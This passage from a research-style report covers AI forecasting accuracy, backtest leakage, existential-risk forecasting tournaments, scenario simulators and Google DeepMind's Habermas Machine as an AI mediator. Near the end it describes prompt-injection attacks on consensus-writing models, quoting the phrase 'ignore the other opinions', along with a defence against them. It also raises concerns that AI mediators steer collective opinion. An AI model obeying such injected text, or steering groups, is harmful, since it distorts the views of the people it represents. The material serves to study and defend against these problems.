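Cassi's system and the superforecasters are the only two that come close to beating the market. Without a correction for the 527 tests, the p-value is 0.004 for Cassi's system and 0.017 for the superforecasters. Dominus considers it fair to omit the correction because others had singled out both beforehand. That reasoning holds for the superforecasters, who were always going to be in the comparison, but it is weaker for Cassi's system, which the Forecasting Research Institute singled out because it ranked high on the same leaderboard. A fairer test would use only questions that resolved after the July announcement.

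The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some mentioned them in their reasoning, so seeing the prices doesn't alone give Cassi an advantage over them. A close match doesn't prove copying, since two good forecasters who read the same news will often agree.

The Financial Times compared an AI system with both the market and superforecasters on the US central bank's interest-rate decisions. According to Good Judgment, the AI system matched the market and relied heavily on it, whereas superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. About a week before the September 2025 meeting, the superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, the market put it in the low 90s, and the AI system had dropped below 90%. The superforecasters were right, but they gained little, because a correct forecast of 92% has a Brier score of only 0.0064, compared with 0 for a correct forecast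 of 100%, and a forecaster who says 100% must be right every time. The market is also unusually hard to beat on interest rates because so many people bet on them.

### Leakage in tests on past questions

The Financial Times tested an AI system on past decisions, with precautions to keep the outcomes from it. Tests on past events are quick because nobody has to wait for the outcomes, but the model may have learned them in training, or a search may return an old article that was updated after the event.

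Telling a model to forget the outcomes of past questions doesn't make it forecast as if it had never known them. In a study that Metaculus cites, there was still a 52% gap in Brier scores (lower is better) between models told to pretend they didn't know the outcomes and models that really didn't know. Metaculus therefore distrusts claims in several papers that AI systems match or beat skilled people on past questions. In one of these papers, an AI system scored 0.0934 on 177 questions, compared with 0.0952 for the human crowd. But the AI system scored 0.0999 before Platt scaling, and nobody had applied the same correction to the crowd's forecasts.

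Metaculus finds a paper on AIA Forecaster more credible. On past ForecastBench questions, the system had a Brier score of 0.108, against 0.111 for the superforecasters (lower is better). Its developers found that 1.65% of search results leaked information from after the forecast date. They also tested it on 64 live questions, but acknowledged that these were too few to show whether it was more or less accurate than the market.

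Leakage doesn't explain the 2026 results from ForecastBench or Metaculus, because those questions were still open when the systems answered. It matters more for developers who test their systems on old questions. They can try a new prompt thousands of times, but if outcomes leak in, they may choose the prompt that best helps the system find leaked outcomes.

### Who uses AI forecasts

Hedge funds are usually the quickest to buy AI forecasts, according to a founder of the start-up Preseen quoted in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Another start-up, Mantic, gives a large American company likely scenarios for regulation in its industry and has also worked for the British government. The article doesn't mention what the government asked or whether the answers changed anything. Cassi said in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461* that institutions already pay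 it for conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely one event is if another happens.

Some users have bet their own money. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. That was the sixth-best return in the market's history and is a poor guide to what a typical user could expect. FutureSearch, another start-up, made 6% on $100,000 over about three months.

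Professional forecasters also use these systems. A forecaster at Mantic treats the company's AI as another professional whose view might improve his own. Good Judgment uses AI to help write questions and reports, but keeps people involved in all its client work. It says that in a small sample it hasn't found language models to be as good as its superforecasters.

For a funder or a small research group, the main attraction of AI forecasts may be their price. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A funder who wanted ten forecasts about each of 50 applications would pay $5 million at $10,000 per forecast, but $1,500 at $3.

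Forethought's design sketches describe ambient superforecasting, a service that would give anyone who asks about the future a forecast as good as a superforecaster's. In *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, Hanania describes Autocast, a new Metaculus tool that comes close to this in form. Users can ask it almost anything, and during a demonstration he and a Metaculus director asked it for the chance of a war between the United States and China.

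Metaculus thinks the obstacle is now product design more than accuracy. Companies' internal prediction markets have failed because they were costly to run, the questions were hard to write, and the results could upset colleagues. An AI forecaster could avoid some of this by adding probabilities to the emails and planning documents people already use. It could also record which forecast a decision relied on and what happened afterwards, which would help show whether forecasts change decisions.

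The tests so far use public questions that public information can settle. Metaculus reviewed roughly 80 outside papers, blogs and benchmarks and found none that tested AI forecasters on an organisation's internal questions with its private documents. A funder who used an AI forecaster to predict whether a research team will finish on time would be relying on a skill that nobody seems to have measured.

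## Forecasting catastrophes and distant events

AI forecasters have roughly caught up with skilled people on questions that resolve within a few months. But a funder trying to prevent human extinction has to think decades ahead, about events that have never happened, and neither people nor AI systems have a track record on such questions. The best evidence on whether short-term forecasting skill carries over to them comes from a tournament between human forecasters.

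### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people forecast threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. About half were superforecasters, and most of the others were specialists from universities, research laboratories and think tanks. The institute called this the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), because it offered money for persuading others as well as for being right.

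The tournament had four stages, as Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes:

1. Participants made their own forecasts.
2. Superforecasters discussed them with other superforecasters, and specialists with other specialists, and everybody could revise.
3. Each group of superforecasters merged with a group of specialists, debated again and revised again.
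4. The merged groups saw each other's forecasts and arguments, and participants could revise one last time.

Accuracy prizes don't work for a question about 2100, because most of the forecasters will be dead by then. The institute promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. On some questions, it also rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. The people who were best at this gave lower estimates of every risk, but their skill at predicting other participants' answers may not extend to predicting the future.

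The table shows median forecasts for 2100 from Clancy, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and the institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*.

| By 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 20% | 9% |
| Humanity goes extinct from any cause | 6% | 1% |
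| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| An engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity within five years | 10.25% | 4% |

A policy decision can depend on which of these columns is used. Clancy, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, modeled whether faster science does more good than harm if it also brings engineered pandemics sooner. In one version of the model, the specialists' extinction forecasts count against faster science if humanity's future is worth more than 100 years of the world's present welfare. With the superforecasters' forecasts, the future would have to be worth enormously more to reach the same conclusion.

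### Why debate changed so few minds

After four months of discussion, neither side had changed the other's views much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically. They find it less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence that they were right, and did so more freely when nobody could prove them wrong for decades. In support of the second explanation, the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These people also overestimated how worried the others would be.

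Participants who commented on the institute's announcement gave more mundane reasons. One wrote that they often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the subject, and that their team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Of the specialists, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The specialists who took part may not have been typical either, since 42% had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

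Better conditions might not have helped much. The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and narrow their disagreement. They expected the best question they found to close the gap by only about one percentage point once it was answered.

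Both groups gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. Their estimates of the chance of an AI disaster within the next thousand years were also fairly close, at 40% and 30%. So they disagreed much more about when AI would become dangerous than about whether it would.

### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

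Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving figures, which favoured these rules. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat extending the trend.

Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. This table shows the probability they gave to the outcomes on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

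| Test | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The specialists did better on AI but worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. The specialists expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. Perhaps the specialists expect all technology to advance faster than the superforecasters do, which would explain both results.

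### What the scores say about extinction

The institute found almost no correlation between participants' near-term accuracy and their views on long-term risk, so the accuracy scores give no reason to prefer a 1% chance of extinction to a 6% chance, or the reverse. Superforecasters were no more accurate than the specialists on the near-term questions, which weakens the common argument that their lower figure deserves more trust because they forecast better.

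The superforecasters' mistakes about AI matter more for some long-range forecasts than for others. Their estimate of the probability of extinction from AI more than quadrupled, from 0.38% to over 1.5%, when they assumed that extremely capable AI would exist by 2070. That is still only about half of the specialists' estimate without that assumption. Different expectations about the speed of AI progress may therefore explain only part of the disagreement, and the rest may concern what such AI would do.

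More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most things people can. Specialists gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The answers will still cover only eight years. Big Think quotes an estimate that it will take 10 to 20 years to begin to tell whether short-run and long-run accuracy are correlated.

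### The rare-event problem

Waiting longer doesn't solve everything, because ordinary scores say very little about rare events. If an event truly happens 1% of the time, a forecaster who always denies the danger has an expected Brier score of 0.0100, only 0.0001 worse than one who always says 1%. When nothing happens, which is 99% of the time, the denier gets the better score by 0.0001. When the event happens, the denier is 0.0199 worse. The standard deviation of this difference is about 0.00199 per question, so over *n* independent questions the standard error of the average is 0.00199 ÷ √*n*. For the expected gap to equal two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck, the test needs

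*n* = (2 × 0.00199 ÷ 0.0001)² ≈ 1,600 questions.

If the events in a set of forecasting questions each have a 1% chance of happening, it takes about 1,600 questions to distinguish a forecaster who says 1% from one who says 0%. About 16 of those events would happen. With only 100 questions, there is a 37% chance that none happens, and then the forecaster who says 0% scores better. If the true chance is 0.1%, the same comparison takes about 16,000 questions. The questions also have to be independent, so asking 1,600 about the same pandemic wouldn't help much.

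The gap between the superforecasters' 1% and the specialists' 6% is easier to detect, but there is only one future to test it on. Researchers who could run independent copies of the world to 2100 and count the extinctions would need about 60 copies to reach two standard errors if the 1% estimate is right, and about 360 if the 6% estimate is right.

If 1% of the events in a set of questions happen, a forecaster who answers 1% every time gets a Brier score of 0.0099. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares models' Brier scores on 3,000 Polymarket questions with the score of a base-rate forecast. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that Brier scores give too much weight to questions with a high base rate.

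A logarithmic score is harsher on a forecaster who denies a risk, because a forecast of 0% gets an infinite penalty the first time the event happens. Until then, the denier still scores best. The choice of score also matters when developers use it to train an AI forecaster. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, compared five scores that all, in theory, reward honest probabilities. The resulting models had fairly similar overall accuracy but made different kinds of mistakes. Training on the logarithmic score gave the best calibration, while training on the Brier score gave the best Brier score. The kind of mistake may matter more than overall accuracy for a model meant to warn of rare dangers.

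People also have trouble putting numbers on tiny risks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, they usually treat a very small probability as zero, but exaggerate it when asked to think about it. In a public survey that accompanied the tournament, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when they answered in percentages. An institute employee guessed that superforecasters and specialists would be less susceptible, but even a much smaller effect could eliminate the difference between the two columns in the tournament's table.

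Questions about more common events are easier to score. In *Forecasting Best Practices*, an interview by the American research organisation RAND, one forecaster finds midrange quantitative forecasts more useful than yes-or-no questions about rare events. For example, a health ministry could ask how many people will catch bird flu next year. The answer would help only if it were a good guide to the chance of a pandemic, and Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) call such proxies for long-run outcomes elusive in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*.

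### Forecasts that depend on a decision

Suppose an AI system gives a 20% chance that a laboratory accident will start a pandemic by 2050. A funder deciding whether a safety programme is worth paying for would also need conditional forecasts, say 20% without the programme and 15% with it. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that officials have neglected forecasts partly because forecasts rarely show what difference a decision would make.

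Prediction markets offer few conditional questions, partly because they must refund every bet if the condition doesn't come true. AI systems don't have this difficulty, and several start-ups already sell conditional forecasts. But Astral Codex Ten, which spoke to people at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The systems seemed not to fully understand what a conditional question was. The experts at the institute expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions. They are working on a benchmark.

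Telling a model how to reason can make its forecasts less accurate. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested many prompts on models such as GPT-4o. Only one had a statistically significant effect after correction for the number of tests, and it reduced accuracy. That prompt, written by a superforecaster, told the model to reason through conditional odds. These models are old now, and newer ones might follow the same advice better.

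Conditional forecasts are also hard to check. If the funder pays for the safety programme, no one can score the forecast for a world without it. The funder can learn over many decisions whether the 15% forecasts are about right, but it can't observe the five-point difference that justified any one decision.

### When a correct conditional forecast misleads

Even a perfect conditional forecast can lead to the wrong decision. In an invented example, half of all countries have risky laboratories, with a 10% chance of a leak this year without strict rules, and half have safe ones, with a 1% chance. Strict rules halve the risk in both groups. But governments tend to adopt them after a scare, so 80% of the countries with risky laboratories have strict rules, compared with 20% of those with safe ones. A perfect forecast would therefore put the chance of a leak at 4.1% in a country with strict rules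 and 2.8% in a country without them, which could lead a government to reject rules that would halve its risk.

| Chance of a leak | Strict rules | No strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| Risky laboratories | 5% | 10% |
| Safe laboratories | 0.5% | 1% |
| All countries | 4.1% | 2.8% |

A forecaster who knows only that a country has strict rules should give it a higher chance of a leak. A minister who reads the bottom row might abolish the rules and double the danger. The minister needs a causal forecast, which estimates how the rules themselves would affect the chance of a leak.

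People at the institute told Astral Codex Ten that an AI system could build a causal forecast from many conditional ones, one for each combination of relevant facts, as in the middle rows of the table. Ten yes-or-no facts give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which would exhaust a human team but might cost an AI user only a little more. At least one company tries something like this, but no study has tested how well it works. The method also depends on having the right facts. A system that didn't know which laboratories were risky would still get the effect of the rules backwards.

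To test causal forecasts properly, researchers need to replay the same events under different conditions. The institute plans to use Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*, in which rival powers build cities, trade and fight. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on as often as they like. If war breaks out in 300 of 1,000 games with a treaty and in 450 of 1,000 without it, the treaty lowers the chance of war by about 15 percentage points. They can then compare an AI forecaster's estimate with that figure. Replays would also help with the rare-event problem, since it is much easier to run 1,600 games than to find 1,600 near-catastrophes to study.

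A good forecaster of Freeciv may know nothing useful about nuclear war, but the test assumes only that accuracy drops similarly in the game and in the real world as questions go from ordinary to conditional to causal. That assumption could well be wrong, because the game has fixed rules and a short list of possible moves, whereas a government can do something nobody thought to list.

### Testing forecasts decades ahead

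A grant for research on preventing engineered pandemics may take 20 years to produce results, so the funder has to judge what the world will look like by then. Astral Codex Ten mentions one study of 25-year forecasts made by people. For AI systems, the ideal test would use a model with no knowledge of recent history. A model trained only on texts from before 1990 could forecast 2015, and researchers could score its forecasts immediately.

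When a model is tested on forecasting past events, it is hard to keep out information from after the forecast date. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018, and the city's virology institute appeared prominently, probably because the search engine's rankings reflected what became important later. They also got GPT-4o to give the correct date of a November 2023 meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi, although its stated knowledge cutoff was in October. They couldn't rule out a lucky guess based on earlier reports of a possible visit.

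The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. In 2021, someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. A model given this question in a 2025 test can infer that the answer is no, because a yes could not be confirmed until 2026.

Forecasts of human extinction are the hardest to test against history, because humanity has always survived. A model that always gives extinction a 0% chance will get a perfect score on every past question about it, however dangerous the past was.

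### Why AI progress has been so hard to forecast

Forecasters also underestimated AI outside the tournament. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem (one of a set of famous math problems) that year. Astral Codex Ten counts this forecast as another failure.

Some experts think this may be one big mistake instead of many separate ones. If AI improves faster than expected at mathematics, it will probably improve faster at reading too. The superforecasters gave the four AI results in the table chances of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. If the results were independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000, which would be strong evidence that the superforecasters forecast poorly. If the results depended entirely on the general speed of AI progress, the chance could have been as high as 2.3%. That would still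 be a bad miss, but even good forecasters occasionally miss that badly.

Superforecasters' usual method may also suit AI badly. They normally start from a base rate and adjust it a little for current events, which works poorly when something grows much faster than it used to. For example, the superforecasters in the tournament expected spending on AI training to grow 6.4% to 11% a year, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. The research group Epoch AI estimated 34% to 91.4%. Over ten years, growth of 11% multiplies spending by about 2.8, and growth of 34% by about 19. The specialists expected 5.7% to 19.5%, so subject knowledge didn't help much.

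Forecasts of AGI are even harder to judge, because people define it differently. Sarma and colleagues, who had language models write most of their report's text and staff check it, cite a large survey of AI researchers. Its median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for full automation of labour. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the forecast in a survey from just one year before. Changing a question's wording can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years.

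People at the institute discussed telling an AI forecaster to pretend that it expects rapid AI progress. They said the forecaster would raise its estimates for all AI questions without working out what would follow from that progress. A funder could instead ask which grants would reduce risk if AI surpassed humans by 2030. But this is a conditional question about AI progress, and AI forecasters have done badly on conditional questions and, separately, on questions about AI progress.

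Sarma and colleagues suggest using forecasts of AGI to choose what to prepare for, as military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. They also propose setting triggers for a change of plan. For example, if AI systems automated more than half of AI research, governments would have to reconsider any plan that assumes slow progress. Somebody would have to measure that share, and the companies best placed to do so may not want to publish it.

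### Machines that write scenarios

A scenario describes how events might unfold and what people could do about them. Organisations usually develop scenarios in workshops with experts, which takes a lot of time and money. Forethought has sketched a program that would do most of the work. A user might ask what would happen if the United States and China agreed to limit AI training. The program would then:

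1. fill in missing details or ask the user to choose them
2. identify the main actors, such as the two governments and the largest AI companies
3. have language models decide what each actor does next
4. have another model, the "game master", judge how these decisions and outside events change the situation
5. repeat this until the scenario ends, and run the whole thing hundreds of times
6. look for common outcomes and the decisions that led to them

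The user could then change the agreement and see whether it survived more often. Even a crude version could be useful if it raised a possibility the user hadn't considered, such as a third country attracting companies that wanted to avoid the limit.

The stories would be much less useful as evidence of what will happen. A detailed story often seems more believable because each step leads naturally to the next, but every added step makes the whole story less likely. If each of five steps has an 80% chance of happening, given the previous ones, the chance that all five happen is only 33%.

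Running the program more often doesn't fix a biased game master. Suppose the game master has four chances to start a war in each run. If it has a 20% probability of starting one each time, war breaks out in 59% of runs. If it is slightly more dramatic and the probability is 30%, war breaks out in 76%. A thousand runs would estimate either number precisely, without showing which is closer to the truth. As Forethought points out, nobody can fully check a scenario about 2030 before 2030, though users can try the program on past crises or compare its early steps with forecasts.

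Wargames may be a good place to start, because players already act out a conflict while a referee decides what happens. Forethought suggests a simulator that plays a game with established rules many times. The rules would limit what the game master could invent, and researchers could compare the AI models' decisions with those of people who had played the same game. A close match would show that the models can imitate wargame players, but not how well those players predict what leaders would do in a real crisis.

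### Joining scenarios to forecasts

RAND and Metaculus have published an exploratory method called integrated strategic forecasting, which uses scenarios to find questions and uses forecasts to check the scenarios. Project managers first agree with the users on a subject and a deadline. Experts then write several scenarios and identify the forces behind them and the signs that would show which way events are going. Forecasters turn those signs into precise questions and keep the ones whose answers would be most valuable.

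A health ministry might start with a scenario in which bird flu causes a pandemic. One sign would be infections between people, so forecasters could ask whether officials will confirm a chain of at least three such infections before July. The question is worth asking if the ministry would order vaccines at a 10% chance but not at 1%, because the forecast could then change its decision.

The forecasts go onto a map that links each question to its scenario. Experts revise the scenarios when the probabilities change or an answer surprises them. The ministry gets an updated briefing in time for its regular planning, and then the process starts again. AI could draft scenarios and update hundreds of forecasts every night, while the experts decide which surprises matter.

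This gives planners an earlier test than waiting to see whether the whole scenario occurs. It works best for dangers that develop through visible steps, as a flu pandemic might. In the institute's later project on advanced AI, the 22 participants spent dozens of hours looking for signs that would settle their disagreement by 2030, but the best one they found would have changed their views very little.

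## Helping groups find common ground with the Habermas Machine

People who disagree about how likely a catastrophe is may still be able to agree on what to do about it. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, an AI mediator, could help them do so. It reads each group member's opinion and writes a statement that the whole group might accept. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people will reach agreement if they deliberate under ideal conditions.

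Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested the machine on 5,734 people in the UK (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). They collected the data in 2023 using versions of Chinchilla, a language model that is now very old.

### How the machine writes a statement

1. Each member of a group of about five privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
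2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 group statements.
3. A second, much smaller model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. The program combines these rankings as if they were votes and picks a winner.
5. The members privately criticise the winning statement.
6. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 with the criticisms added, and the members say whether they prefer the old statement or the new one.

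In the main experiments, the program ran its simulated election several times, so members saw several statements, which they ranked themselves before criticising the winner. The process took about 15 minutes per question, and members never spoke to each other.

The second model learned from rankings by earlier participants. For each person, it gives every statement a score *r*, and the chance that the person prefers statement 1 to statement 2 is

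1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Equal scores give each statement a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring statement a 73% chance. Training adjusts the model until these chances fit the choices people made. In a follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) credit the simulated election more than any other part of the system for the statements that groups endorsed strongly.

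### A ranking with three people and three statements

Suppose three researchers have made a discovery that somebody could misuse. The machine has drafted three statements: A (publish everything), B (publish the findings but not the method) and C (publish nothing). It predicts these rankings:

| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | C | B | A |
| Chloe | B | A | C |

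Each statement is somebody's favourite, so counting first choices gives a three-way tie. The machine uses the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs. Ben and Chloe prefer B to A, and Ana and Chloe prefer B to C. B wins both comparisons by two votes to one and becomes the group statement.

Sometimes no statement beats all the others. If four people in a group of nine rank the statements A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and three rank them C, A, B, then A beats B by 7 to 2, B beats C by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4. The Schulze method compares each pair by the strongest chain of victories from one to the other, where a chain's strength is the smallest winning vote in it. A reaches C through B with at least 6 votes at each step, while C beats A with only 5, so A wins. The method also keeps near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, which matters when one model writes all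 16.

### What the experiments found

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. These mediators received training and a bonus for each statement that the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' averaged 105, but participants still endorsed the machine's more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

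This is a modest win over mediators who weren't professionals. Neither they nor the machine could revise a statement after criticism. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority view. The machine's bigger advantage is speed, since it needed seconds and the mediators needed several minutes.

Criticism improved the statements. In three experiments, participants preferred the revised statement 64% to 68% of the time. They might have liked whatever came last, so in another experiment the researchers compared the revisions with new statements generated without the criticisms. Participants ranked the revisions higher.

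The groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the two sides, so a group that splits 80% to 20% scores 60. The average score rose by about 8 points. In a group of five with nobody neutral, one person changing sides moves the score by 40 points, so the average rise amounts to about one net switch in every five discussions. In one experiment, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups moved similarly when a human mediator's statement won, which suggests the procedure may matter more than the machine.

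On average, the group statements gave minority views at least as much weight as their share of the group. The researchers placed each text on a line between "disagree" and "agree" and calculated the weight of each side's opinions in the group statement. If the minority sits at 0 and the majority at 1, a statement at 0.71 gives the minority a weight of 0.29. That was the average in the first statements, and it matched the minorities' average share of the groups, 29%. In the statements revised after criticism, the minority's weight rose to 0.36. People still moved towards the majority somewhat more often than towards the minority.

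The last experiment imitated a citizens' assembly, in which a representative sample of the public discusses policy. The 200 participants met online for three one-hour sessions and discussed nine questions, without the expert testimony that real assemblies usually have. Opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of them:

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
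| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strong for the first two shifts and marginal for the other three. Views on Brexit didn't change.

### Newer systems and trials

No independent team seems to have repeated the comparison with human mediators. Newer language models probably write better statements, but a better model may not be enough without the special training. When Tessler and colleagues gave the task to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that lacked this training, it did worse than their Chinchilla system.

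One successor to the Habermas Machine uses AI in place of the participants as well as the mediator. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where an AI agent interviews its user, remembers the answers and joins discussions on the user's behalf. The agents write opinions, propose group statements and rank them, and the site uses the Schulze method to pick the winner. Users can correct anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them the agent's action that is most likely to misrepresent them. By May 2026, the site had 159 agents and 140 discussions.

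Opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users were more alike than those written after an interview on the topic, with average similarities of 0.745 and 0.649 on a scale where 1 is the closest match in meaning. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words. Agents with more information about their users didn't write more distinctive opinions. Only 33 opinions came from interviews on the topic, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the opinions sometimes reflect the model's tendencies instead of the user's views.

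Simulated people also agree too easily. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave AI agents the starting answers of people who had discussed a logic puzzle in groups. In the fairest comparisons, full consensus was 34 to 44 percentage points more common among the agents than among the people, and agreement among the agents did not indicate that their answer was right. A developer who tests a mediator only on simulated groups will therefore probably overrate it.

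A British trial called Waves uses AI and other software to bring more people into local decisions. According to Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, more than 1,200 residents of Camden, in London, answered a question about social care, and 41 of them then discussed the subject online. Some of the discussion had no human facilitator, and software prompted people who hadn't spoken. In those sessions, between 83% and 93% felt they had opportunities to share their ideas, but some groups sat in silence at first and some quiet people hardly spoke. Demos published these reflections with half of the trial still to finish, so they don't show whether the council changed its plans. mySociety describes a second trial, in which South Staffordshire Council will use the tools to prepare its next local plan.

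### Agreement on words but not on action

A machine that looks for the most acceptable wording may favour vague statements. For example, two AI companies might both endorse the sentence "we will release powerful models only when they are safe", even if one plans to release its model tomorrow and the other to wait a year. Tessler and colleagues didn't see this problem in small groups, but in 2026 they warned that large groups might get short, bland statements.

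They reply that common ground doesn't have to mean full agreement. A statement can record that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, which gives the next meeting an agenda. This helps if the statement is specific, but specific statements may be harder to agree on. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a statement and had two AI models judge how well each statement represented the group and how easily a policymaker could act on it. No method ranked first on both measures. The study used only ten discussions, and human judges might disagree with the AI models. A group could check its agreement by asking each member separately what the statement commits them to do next week.

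Other critics object to the goal of finding common ground. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that Habermas didn't want people to organise discussion around reaching consensus. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, examines the idea of democracy built into the machine's design. Tessler and colleagues respond that the machine only makes proposals, which people are free to reject.

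I find the objection most convincing for questions of fact. The superforecasters and specialists in the existential-risk tournament gave very different chances of human extinction. A mediator could easily write a sentence that both groups accept, such as "the risk deserves more research", but a funder would learn more from the two numbers and the reasons behind them. The Habermas Machine also doesn't check facts, so a badly informed group may get a well-written statement that repeats its mistakes.

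### Whether the machine steers the group

Whoever drafts a text can influence the people who sign it. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) cites research in which language models gave left-leaning answers to opinion polls. Four of the five shifts in the virtual assembly were towards positions more common on the British left, so it is reasonable to suspect that the machine influenced them.

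Tessler and colleagues tested whether the machine steers groups by checking whether groups moved further towards a position when its statements leaned that way. They found no statistically significant link, although the estimate was in the direction of steering and a larger study might find a small effect. They also found that 96% of the group statements fell within the range of the members' own opinions. The machine could still influence people within that range, for instance by putting a particular argument first.

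A small bias matters more if an AI system rewrites people's messages over a long period. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* models this situation. In an invented example, people base 20% of their opinion on their original view and 80% on what they hear from others, and an AI system moves every message 1 point towards "agree" on a 100-point scale. After one exchange, the average opinion has moved by 0.8 points. The system then moves the next messages by another point, so the shift grows to 1.44 points and eventually to 4. This cumulative effect would be small for a committee that used the machine once but might be large for one that used it every week for years.

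### How participants can game it

The machine treats what people write as their real views. In the example with three researchers, Ana wants to publish everything, but B wins. Suppose she pretends to hate B so convincingly that the machine predicts the ranking A, C, B for her. Now C beats B, B beats A and A beats C, all by two votes to one. If the machine breaks this three-way tie at random, Ana has a one-in-three chance of getting her favourite, but also a one-in-three chance of getting C, which she likes least. She would have to know the others' views to try this, but colleagues often know each other's views.

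A cruder method is prompt injection, or hiding instructions to the AI system in one's own text, such as writing "ignore the other opinions" in the middle of a paragraph about social care. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) tests such attacks on ordinary language models that write consensus statements, using opinions from a 2023 experiment in the UK. The attacks could amplify one view, erase another or change the subject. A defence that detects injected text, puts opinions into a structured form and trains the model further made the models much less likely to write statements that took the wrong side of an issue. Attackers may respond to better detectors with cleverer attacks.

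Letting everyone read all the submissions would expose crude attacks but not Ana's exaggeration, and it would remove the privacy that encourages people to be honest.

### What people lose when they don't talk

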